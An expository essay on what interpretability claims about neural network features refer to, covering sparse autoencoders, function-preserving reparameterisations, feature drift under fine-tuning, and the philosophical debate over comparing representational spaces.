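# What a claim about a neural network feature refers to: one network, or any system with the same representational structure

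## Features, activation spaces and the ambiguity in a feature claim

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. The people who design the procedure do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

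Findings in this field are often feature claims, which state that a network represents or uses a certain property of its input, as in "this network has a feature for French text". Such a claim can refer to the one network that the researcher examined, to any system whose internal representations have the same structure, or to the networks that a certain kind of training tends to produce. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that different papers use "feature" for different targets of inference, which makes results hard to compare.

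### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. One common function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The layer's output for a given input is its activation vector. A vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A single entry, together with its axis, is called a unit or neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each word or word fragment also has a running vector called the residual stream. Every block of the network reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

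Much later work builds on the view of features in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In this view, a feature is a property of the input, and the network represents it by a direction in activation space. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for every other feature present. In the best-known illustration, which uses word embeddings (the vectors that a language model assigns to words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

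These directions need not line up with the axes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active for images of cats and for images of cars. Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons by superposition. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them, if few features are present at once. In one of their toy networks, five rarely present features formed the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space.

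Two training runs with the same architecture and data but different random starting points, called seeds, end with different weights and so produce two different networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Trott's experiments used Pythia language models of four sizes, with nine seeds at each size, all trained on the same data.

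### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidate features

If features are directions and the directions can point anywhere, a researcher needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that proposes candidates. The researcher runs the original network over a large body of text, records the activation vectors h of one layer, and trains the autoencoder on them. Its first half, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z:

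z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from that list:

ĥ = b + Dz

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z gives the strength with which the autoencoder uses that direction for the input at hand. One such entry is a latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give a common training objective, which is to make the average of

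‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

as small as possible. The term Ω(z) is a penalty that grows with the activity in z, often the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and λ sets its weight.

Both terms are necessary. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could simply copy h through, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for the penalty. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), explains that the penalty alone could produce sparse codes that no longer represent the original activation, and that the reconstruction term prevents this. With both terms, the autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of thousands. The order of the dictionary's columns is arbitrary.

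The objective has no term for meaning or for what the original network does with a direction. Someone assigns meaning afterwards, by reading the passages on which a latent is most active, noticing that they are all in French, and labelling it "French text". For Joshi and colleagues, the evidence up to this point supports only the claim that the method has found a sparse basis that reconstructs the training activations well. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between the recovery of a true underlying structure, the accuracy of a latent's description, its place in the network's own computation, and its usefulness for some task. A latent can do well on one of these and fail on another. Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds among the method's failure modes.

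### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has a second ambiguity, independent of the first, because it can refer to part of a network or to part of what the network represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post by a philosopher who works on representation in minds and brains, collects examples from two founding papers of the field. In one of them, "features are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network. The same paper also uses the word for parts of dogs, when it mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads".

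Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what that state represents, such as the property of being in French. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that this distinction separates research into what networks represent from research into how they represent it. The distinction matters for a feature claim because two networks can represent the same content with different vehicles. For example, one network might represent French with a single neuron, and another with a direction that involves hundreds of neurons.

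Linking a vehicle to a content requires evidence. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence into four kinds. The paper is about brains, but its scheme also fits neural networks. Let s be the property of interest (such as whether the text is French), r be the layer's response, and n be other properties, such as topic. H measures how much a quantity varies, and I measures how much information one quantity carries about another.

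- Sensitivity, I(s;r)/H(s), is high when one can read off from the response whether the text is French.
- Specificity, I(s;r)/H(r), is high when most changes in the response go with changes in language.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), is high when the response ignores topic and the like once the language is fixed.
- Functionality is causal: later processing must make use of the response.

All of these depend on which other properties the experimenter thinks of. Pohl and colleagues imagine testing for ripeness with a kind of apple that is red when ripe, so that a response to colour is mistaken for a response to ripeness. A direction that tracks accented letters could be mistaken for a French feature in the same way.

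### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of "feature" without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. This is too broad because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of features, yet all three are functions of the input. Another definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. This excludes cases the researchers wanted to keep, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network uses but no chemist has yet recognised.

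The working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* is that a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many kinds of vision networks above some minimal size. The paper calls this definition slightly circular and says in a footnote that it helps little with the much more common case of features that researchers only suspect exist in superposition.

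This last definition applies to networks in general. It depends on what networks across a range of sizes reliably do, so examining one network cannot settle whether something is a feature in this sense. A direction that tracks French in one network would not count if no larger network ever gave French a neuron. French could also be a feature even if the network under study has no neuron for it. The definition thus incorporates a version of the universality hypothesis, the conjecture that different networks learn the same features.

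Later definitions instead tie a feature to one network. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a layer's representation space a feature and leave its meaning to be established by further evidence. Such a feature belongs to one network because the subspace is part of that network's representation space. Bereska and Gavves also define features relative to a given network, as the units of its representations that do not decompose into simpler independent factors, though they expect different systems to converge on similar abstractions. Two papers that both report "a feature for French" may therefore be making different kinds of claim.

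### The same function in other coordinates

A very small network illustrates how much the meaning of a feature claim depends on its wording. The network's last hidden layer has two units and no nonlinear function, and its activation vector is h = (h₁, h₂). The output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂, with readout weights w = (2, 1). The first unit has the value 4 for French sentences and 0 for English ones. The second unit's value depends on the topic, and is 1 for cats and 3 for the weather. The French feature is therefore the direction (1, 0).

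If we rotate the whole activation space by 90 degrees, every pair (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Rotating the readout weights in the same way changes w to (−1, 2). The result is a second network, which we can build by changing only the weights into and out of the layer.

| Input | h before | h after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le chat dort | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | 9 |
| The cat sleeps | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
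| Il pleut | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 11 |
| It is raining | (0, 3) | (−3, 0) | 3 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, because rotating both vectors leaves their weighted sum unchanged. In the second network, direction (0,1) separates French from English, and (1,0) tracks topic with the sign reversed. The statement "the French feature is direction (1,0)" is therefore true of the first network but not the second.

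Distances stay the same after the rotation. "Le chat dort" is still 4 away from its English translation and 2 away from "Il pleut". One step along the French direction still raises the output by 2. Sensitivity, specificity and invariance are also unchanged, since they depend only on which inputs get the same response and which get different ones. A sparse autoencoder can't identify the "real" coordinates either, because if its dictionary is rotated with the layer, each latent is active on the same sentences as before and the reconstruction error is the same.

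### Which changes real networks allow

The example needed a layer without a nonlinear function because a ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so it could not produce the vector (−1, 4). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only linear changes of coordinates that pass through a ReLU layer intact are those that reorder the units and multiply each one by a positive number. Reordering only renumbers the axes. Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights by some α and divides its outgoing weights by α, which leaves what the network computes unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis because its axes are special in this way, and they reserve the word "neuron" for units in layers of this kind.

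Unlike rotation, rescaling changes the distances between activations while preserving the function. In a layer without a nonlinear function, we can apply any invertible matrix M to the activations without changing the outputs, provided that the following weights absorb its inverse. If we stretch the topic axis of the small network tenfold and divide the second readout weight by ten, the outputs are the same, but "Le chat dort" is now 20 away from "Il pleut" and still 4 away from "The cat sleeps". Its nearest neighbour used to be the other French sentence and is now its own translation. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one nonlinear hidden layer and found pairs that compute exactly the same function although their tables of similarities between inputs are almost uncorrelated.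 More spare units leave more room for such differences.

In a transformer, the natural place to apply a rotation is the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that any rotation or reflection Q of the stream leaves the network's output unchanged if every matrix that writes into the stream is multiplied by Q and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by the inverse of Q. The same Q must be used for the embeddings, all the layers and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) stresses.

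The proof depends on the normalisation layers between the blocks. The simpler kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its length. A rotation does not change lengths, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries and multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. Both of these steps depend on the choice of axes, so one cannot rotate a LayerNorm network directly. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the two steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, which gives an RMSNorm network with the same output. They treat RMSNorm layers with learned scales the same way. They then rotated the stream so that the unimportant directions lined up with axes, and deleted those axes. For the language model Llama-2 70B, this removed up to 25% of the parameters and kept 99% of the performance on their test tasks.

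A change of coordinates that leaves a trained network's function unchanged can still affect training. Adam, a widely used optimiser, adjusts its step separately for each weight, so its result can depend on the choice of axes. In an experiment reported in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed the matrix that Adam arrived at by about a third of its size, while ordinary gradient descent gave the same answer up to rounding error. This may be why trained transformers have a few residual-stream axes with unusually large values. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes these axes and the hypothesis that the optimiser causes them. Coordinates that the architecture leaves free can therefore still reflect how a particular network was trained.

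### Four readings of one claim

Take the claim "network A has a feature for French text". It has four readings.

- On the particular reading, A itself, with the weights it has, represents French text by a certain direction in a certain layer.
- On the structural reading, French text has a certain place in A's pattern of relations among inputs, and any system with the same pattern has the feature as well.
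- On the population reading, networks of A's class, such as all those with its architecture and training data, tend to represent French text, and A is a sample from that class.
- On the tool-relative reading, a certain method applied to A with certain data, for instance a sparse autoencoder of a given size, yields a latent that is active on French text.

The choice decides which observations would refute the claim, and whether anyone may assume it of a new network, B.

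| Reading | What would refute it | Can it pass to B without new tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Particular | Better-controlled tests on A show that the direction tracks something else | No |
| Structural | A system has the same structure as A and lacks the feature | Yes, once someone has shown that B has the structure |
| Population | The feature is rare in a fair sample of the class | Yes, as a probability, if B belongs to the class |
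| Tool-relative | The same method on A with the same data yields no such latent | No |

Suppose a laboratory trains B from a new seed, looks for a French feature and finds none. On the particular reading, this result has no bearing on A. On the population reading, it lowers the estimated frequency of the feature but does not refute the claim by itself. On the structural reading, its relevance depends on whether A and B have the same structure, which must be measured separately. The stretched network above shows that the answer can depend on which differences the measure ignores. On the tool-relative reading, it matters whether the laboratory used the same method with the same settings.

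Even the strictest particular reading allows a feature claim to transfer in one case. If B is a rotated copy of A, anyone who knows the rotation can compute the French direction in B without an experiment. For networks trained from different seeds, no such rotation is known in advance. Experiments are needed to find out whether a rotation, or some looser map, carries the activations of one approximately onto those of the other, and much of the disagreement between the readings depends on the answer.

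## The view that a feature claim is about one particular network

On this view, "network A has a feature for French text" is about A and its weights, much as a bug report is about one program. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) also compares networks to software. It describes interpretability as reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates from its compiled form alone. In this analogy, the weights are the compiled program, the architecture is the machine that runs it, the activations are its memory, and a neuron or feature direction is a variable.

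The analogy also gives a reason to study weights. A network accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn what it does by trying them. A programmer has the same difficulty with an unfamiliar program, but can read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also such a description. But a weight only determines how one activation affects a later one, so interpreting it requires knowing what the activations represent. Olah therefore considers finding understandable variables arguably the central task. Another program may contain a similar variable, but finding out requires examining that program.

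The usual tests of feature claims also concern one network. A researcher might delete the French direction from A's activations and see whether A still continues French text in French. Joshi and colleagues treat the claim that a latent controls a behaviour as a claim about causal influence within the model. They also point out that one such test establishes little. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, the result shows that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will persist with new kinds of prompts. If the evidence does not automatically extend to new prompts for the same network, a defender of the particular reading can reasonably ask why it should extend to a different network.

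There is also a practical argument for this view. Suppose an auditor has to find out whether the model in a hospital's triage software tracks patients' ethnicity and uses it in its advice. It is not enough to know that most such models do not, because this one could be an exception.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as the search for explanations with four properties.

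- Model-level: the explanation is about the neural network, and not about the software system around it.
- Ontic: it refers to real entities. An explanation on which the aether pushes a pen off a desk fails this condition.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of causes without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no such chain.
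- Falsifiable: observations could show it to be wrong.

The term "model-level" contrasts a model with a system, not with a class of networks, so it does not establish the particular reading. A system also includes the method for choosing words from the model's output, and often prompts, tools and other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explanations of the model alone may not account for what a complex system does. The hospital's auditor would therefore have to examine more than the weights.

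The causal-mechanistic condition is more relevant. It distinguishes mechanistic explanation from nomological explanation, which appeals to a general law. For example, a nomological explanation of why a metal rod expands cites the law that metals expand when heated, while a mechanistic one describes how the rod's atoms vibrate more strongly and move apart. (Trott draws a related distinction between studying cases and seeking general laws.) "Networks trained on multilingual text form French features" would be a nomological explanation. However, the account of the vibrating atoms is true of every metal rod, so an explanation can be mechanistic without being about a single object.

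Their definition of faithfulness ties an explanation to one network. An explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that the intermediate activations E gives for each layer closely match M's on inputs from D. Matching outputs is not enough, so an explanation can be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another even if the two always give the same outputs.

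Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that features are real, although nobody can read them directly off the weights. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if the entities they describe did not exist. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, it probably describes what the network does. They conclude that each network has a unique underlying explanation. Predictive success does not seem to establish uniqueness, since two explanations could divide the same activations into different features and predict them equally well. They treat whether different networks learn the same concepts as a separate question, which they call universality. Their account therefore fits the view that a feature claim is about one particular network but does not require it.

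### From an exact copy to a new architecture

The cases below explore how strictly we should take "one particular network". They start with network A, which has a French direction in one of its layers, and differ from it by increasing amounts.

| Compared with A | What differs | Does the claim about the French direction carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing but the hardware | Yes, word for word |
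| Reordered copy | The order of the units | Yes, after renumbering |
| Rotated copy | The axes of the residual stream | Yes, after applying the known rotation |
| Fine-tuned version | Weights, after further training from A | Unknown, but A's direction can serve as a first guess |
| New seed | Weights, from a separate training run | Unknown, and no direction to try |
| New architecture | Usually also the number of layers and units | Unknown, and the layers may not correspond |

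A company may run the same weights on thousands of machines, and nobody would repeat an audit for each machine. So "one network" already means one set of weights, not one physical object.

The reordered copy's weights are a different list of numbers, but a layer's output is a sum over its hidden units, so swapping units 7 and 12 along with all their weights doesn't change it. Theiss and colleagues call this permutation symmetry. A claim that names unit 7 must now name unit 12, but almost everyone would say the French feature is still there. Otherwise, nothing known about a network would apply once it was saved with its units in a different order. So even the view that a feature claim is about one particular network needs a rule for when two sets of weights count as the same network.

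In the rotated copy, the change is larger but equally harmless, because the surrounding weights compensate for the rotation Q. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rotation cancels before each block applies its nonlinear function and returns only when the block writes its result, so the neurons inside each block have the same activations in both networks. A claim about one of those neurons therefore applies to both networks, while a claim about a direction v in the residual stream becomes a claim about Qv in the rotated copy.

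Researchers can use such copies to check whether a measurement describes the network or only its coordinates. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis this way. Parallel analysis decides how many principal components of a set of activations to keep. It keeps a component if it is larger than expected from data in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately. A rotation doesn't change the components' sizes but does change the shuffled data, so it can change how many components are kept. Karasan used this count in a score that classifies whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence for an answer. Across five language models, coordinate changes that preserved the models' functions altered a median of 79% of the counts and 26% of the classifications. Repeating the shuffle with new random numbers altered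 none of 1,200 classifications.

Karasan concludes that a statistic meant to describe a model's function must have the same value in every equivalent version of the model. By this criterion, "A has a direction that separates French from English" is acceptable as a claim about the network, while "that direction is (1, 0)" is a claim about its coordinates.

### The reply that only equivalent copies count

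A defender of the particular reading can accept such a rule and keep it narrow. Two sets of weights count as the same network if and only if a known change of coordinates converts each layer's activations in one into those in the other, and the neighbouring weights absorb the change exactly. This boundary is well justified because it separates cases where one can calculate the counterpart of every direction and intervention from cases where one has to experiment. It also meets Joshi and colleagues' demand that anyone making an interpretability claim state the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

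The rule has to mention activations, because two networks can reach the same outputs through different internal computations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry by outputs alone, as a transformation g of the weights θ for which f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) on every input x. That definition would be too broad for feature claims. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under standard assumptions, models with the same behaviour have final layers related by an invertible linear map plus a shift, but the result does not cover earlier layers, where a French feature may well be.

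Computer scientists face a similar problem with algorithms. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a machine that divides by repeated subtraction. They also give examples in which a series of small changes turns one algorithm into a quite different one, with no obvious point where the first becomes the second. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice of equivalence rule subjective. A later paper, also titled *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no relation with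 a distance between algorithms.

The defender does not need a general theory of algorithms, because the rule for networks is exact. Tiny modifications are harder for the defender to dismiss. After a single further step of training, A no longer satisfies the rule, even if the French direction works as well as before. Pruning, which deletes weights to reduce the computation a network needs, shows that a modified network's distance from the original matters. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder made for the language model Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with half their weights deleted. The autoencoder left 1.1% of the variance in activations unexplained for the original, 2.4% for a copy pruned by a method called Wanda, and 7.7% for a copy pruned by deleting the smallest weights. Neither copy is equivalent to the original, but the Wanda copy is clearly closer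 to it.

One could widen the rule to cover similar networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model whose outputs stay within a set error of a circuit's outputs on a given task, so different circuits can share an interpretation. But whether a claim covers another network then depends on the interpretation's level of detail, since every circuit is also a trivial interpretation of itself.

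The defender's better answer is to separate what a claim means from what it is evidence for. The claim is about A and its exact equivalents, but it also supports a testable prediction about networks very similar to A. Because developers constantly update their models, the practical value of feature claims depends on how often such predictions are correct.

### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a narrower set of examples. Developers use it, for instance, to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. The new network inherits the original network's coordinates, so a researcher can apply the original's sparse autoencoder to it directly.

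In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and tested them on the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat data raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. The autoencoders thus remained usable, but the latents in use changed much more. For 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two models' activations pointed in clearly different directions (a cosine similarity below 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). On those tokens, the latents active in both models made up only 10 to 50% of those active in either.

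Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five latents were in both sets. Removing a direction built from the chat model's set cut the rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's set cut it only to about 70%. They conclude that fine-tuning put existing features to new use. In the previous section's terms, a vehicle can survive while its content changes, so a label given to a latent in the base model may be wrong for the chat model. But the base model received the instructions without the chat format, which may explain part of the difference.

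Summary measures of similarity can hide such changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, with at most 2,000 training examples each. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers tested, but the latents of a fixed autoencoder diverged much more, especially in the late layer.

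| Task | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so it is less reassuring than it looks. But the latents may exaggerate the change. Each latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch it on or off without much effect on what the network does next.

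Directions also differ in how much they change during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. In an abstract among the INTERPLAY workshop's *Accepted Papers*, Du, Li and colleagues report that the truthfulness direction is very similar before and after post-training, and that interventions using it carry over. They also report that the refusal direction differs between the two models and transfers poorly.

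Autoencoders transfer less well when the model has changed more. In a paper accepted by the same workshop, Friedman, Gupta and colleagues studied Gemma 2 2B and PaliGemma 2 3B, a model built from it that also takes images. Autoencoders trained on Gemma had difficulty reconstructing PaliGemma's activations, and 37% of their features were less active in PaliGemma. A less active feature may still track the same property, though.

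Newer work on such models suggests that the old dictionary still helps. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted autoencoders from Llama 3.1 8B to an image-reading model built on it, and found that autoencoders trained from random starting values performed worst. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) extends the method to three such models. It argues that activations on text keep the language model's basis, while training on image tokens tends to rotate the dictionary more. If so, a claim about French text is more likely to remain true than the Gemma result alone suggests.

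*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* introduced a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. According to the announcement, every autoencoder trained on a base model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model, so the builders did not rely on transfer alone. This fits the particular reading, on which a result from one network is a good starting point for another but should be tested again there.

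When a network is retrained with a new seed, a researcher doesn't even have a starting point for finding the same feature and must first match features across the two networks. A new architecture usually makes this harder, but not always. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer's residual stream can be moved into a space with more dimensions without changing the function the network computes. Under the narrow rule, the wider transformer is still network A, but a network trained with a new seed generally is not, even if it has A's exact architecture and training data.

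## The view that a feature claim is about any system with the same structure

On the structural reading, the claim that network A has a feature for French text can also be true of network B, trained from a different seed. It is true of B if B's activations for French text relate to its activations for other inputs in the same way that A's do, though the direction that represents French text may differ between the two networks.

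Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, use word embeddings to argue for this kind of view. If someone trains embeddings twice with the same algorithm on the same text, the vector for "cat" points in a different direction each time, because each run starts from random vectors. But a simple transformation maps one set of vectors onto the other. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the information about a word lies in how its vector relates to all the others, and that a vector on its own has no meaning. Their argument raises the empirical question of whether a simple transformation is always enough, and the philosophical question of whether relations could be enough to give a vector its meaning. The philosophical dispute began with much smaller networks.

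### From state spaces to Fodor and Lepore's challenge

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in activation space, and that concepts with similar meanings lie close together. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list psychological findings that this would explain, including that people largely agree about which things are similar and that they identify a word faster right after a related one.

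Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, also philosophers, objected in 1992 that if two people's concepts of a dog are similar because they have similar positions in the same space, we need a way to tell when two people have the same space.

1. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
2. The dimensions of a space of concepts are properties that matter to meaning, such as size or animacy.
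3. So before anyone can compare positions, they must establish that a dimension of one space means the same as a dimension of the other.
4. Sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Networks have the same problem. "Le chat dort" could have the coordinates (4, 1) in both network A and network B, but if the first axis tracks language in A and topic in B, the match is a coincidence.

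Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of semantic holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all their other thoughts. They held that this would make communication and language learning impossible, since no two people think all the same things. If holism applied strictly to networks, a network that had also learned Finnish would share no features with A, because every concept in it would have at least one new neighbour.

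### Laakso and Cottrell's experiments

Laakso and Cottrell accepted that relations to other representations determine meaning, but denied that a comparison has to begin with the dimensions. On their proposal, points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they have the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces. To compare two networks, one gives both the same m inputs and computes, within each network, the straight-line distance between every pair of activation vectors. This yields two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the spaces are. The networks can have different numbers of units, since a distance is a single number in a space of any size. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly scaling a space doesn't change the result.

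The two-unit network has the activation vectors (4, 1) for "Le chat dort", (0, 1) for "The cat sleeps", (4, 3) for "Il pleut" and (0, 3) for "It is raining". The six distances between them are 4, 4, 2, 2, 4.47 and 4.47. A rotated copy has the same distances, so the correlation between the two sets is 1. In a copy with the topic axis stretched tenfold, the distances are 4, 4, 20, 20, 20.4 and 20.4, and their correlation with the original distances is −0.32, even though both networks give the same output for every input. Anyone who uses this correlation as a criterion of meaning has to explain why distances matter when they can change this much without affecting what the network does.

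In their first experiment, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four encodings, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species.

- The "real" encoding consisted of 12 readings of the light at different wavelengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 readings as eight binary digits.
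- The Gaussian encoding spread each reading over five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The sequential encoding left out the light altogether and gave only the three digits of the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

They trained five networks per encoding, each with three hidden units and its own random starting weights. In the second experiment, they used only two encodings, the real one, now with all 61 original readings, and a variant of the sequential one. They varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

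| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian encodings with each other | Above 0.8 |
| Sequential encoding with the other three | Somewhat lower |
| Second experiment: same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average, for both encodings |
| Second experiment: real with sequential encoding | About 0.3 |

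On this task, neither the starting weights nor the number of hidden units made much difference. The hidden layers also did not simply copy their inputs, because in the second experiment the distances between hidden-layer activations correlated with the distances between inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one.

The agreement across encodings is weaker evidence than it looks. The real and Gaussian inputs had almost perfectly correlated distances before any network processed them, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Laakso and Cottrell had not expected this. Only the sequential inputs were almost unrelated to the rest, so they are the real test of whether different "senses" lead to the same structure. They gave the lowest figures. Even these inputs carried some information about colour, because the list was sorted by colour, starting with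 115 reds and then 120 yellows. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the fall to 0.3 mainly to shorter training. If they are right, two networks that have learned the same five categories can still differ considerably in structure until they have trained for long enough.

The shared categories may also explain part of the agreement. A network that groups each colour into its own cluster will have short distances within colours and long ones between them, whatever else it has learned. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) extended the method to many more networks. Those that categorised colours developed consistent structures, which also matched human judgements of colour. In networks that recognised faces, the relations among categories could vary between networks and did not always match intuitive similarities between faces. Colour may therefore have been a favourable choice of task.

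### Neural dimensions and semantic dimensions

Churchland welcomed the colour experiments as "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the experiments answered a different question. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or animacy. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore wanted to know how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts, and they saw no reason to assume that such similar brain states have similar contents.

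Fodor and Lepore illustrate the gap with the concept of a rock. One person has only the dimensions hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light. A second person has the same three dimensions and places rocks at the same point on each, but also has a dimension for animacy and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Although the two people agree on every dimension they share, Fodor and Lepore think their concepts of a rock clearly differ.

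This example works against Churchland's suggestion that one can compare a small space with a matching part of a larger one. It is less effective against the correlation of distances, which uses every dimension. If the second person's animacy dimension moves rocks away from turtles and towards cats, the distances change and the correlation drops. But the measure doesn't determine how far the correlation can drop while two people still share a concept. Fodor and Lepore raise this problem with two people who have the same concept of Nebraska, except that only one has heard of Guadalajara and has a view about how far away it is.

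They also doubt that similarity of content could replace sameness of content. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory of meaning on which "dead" could stand for either would make some true sentences false. Things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect, as with two landscapes that are alike except that one has a tiger in it.

A related difficulty for the structural reading is that similarity is not transitive. If network A's distances correlate with network B's at 0.8, and B's with network C's at 0.8, then A's and C's may correlate at only 0.28. "Any system with the same structure as A" picks out a definite class of networks if "same" means exactly the same. If it means similar above some threshold, the class depends on which network one starts from, and B could share a feature with both A and C even though A and C do not share it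 with each other.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defends a version of Churchland's programme. He points out that Fodor and Lepore's complaint about spaces of different sizes assumes that each hidden unit stands for one semantic dimension. Shea instead treats clusters of activations as the vehicles of content. Two networks with different numbers of hidden units can sort the same samples into the same clusters, and those clusters can then have the same contents.

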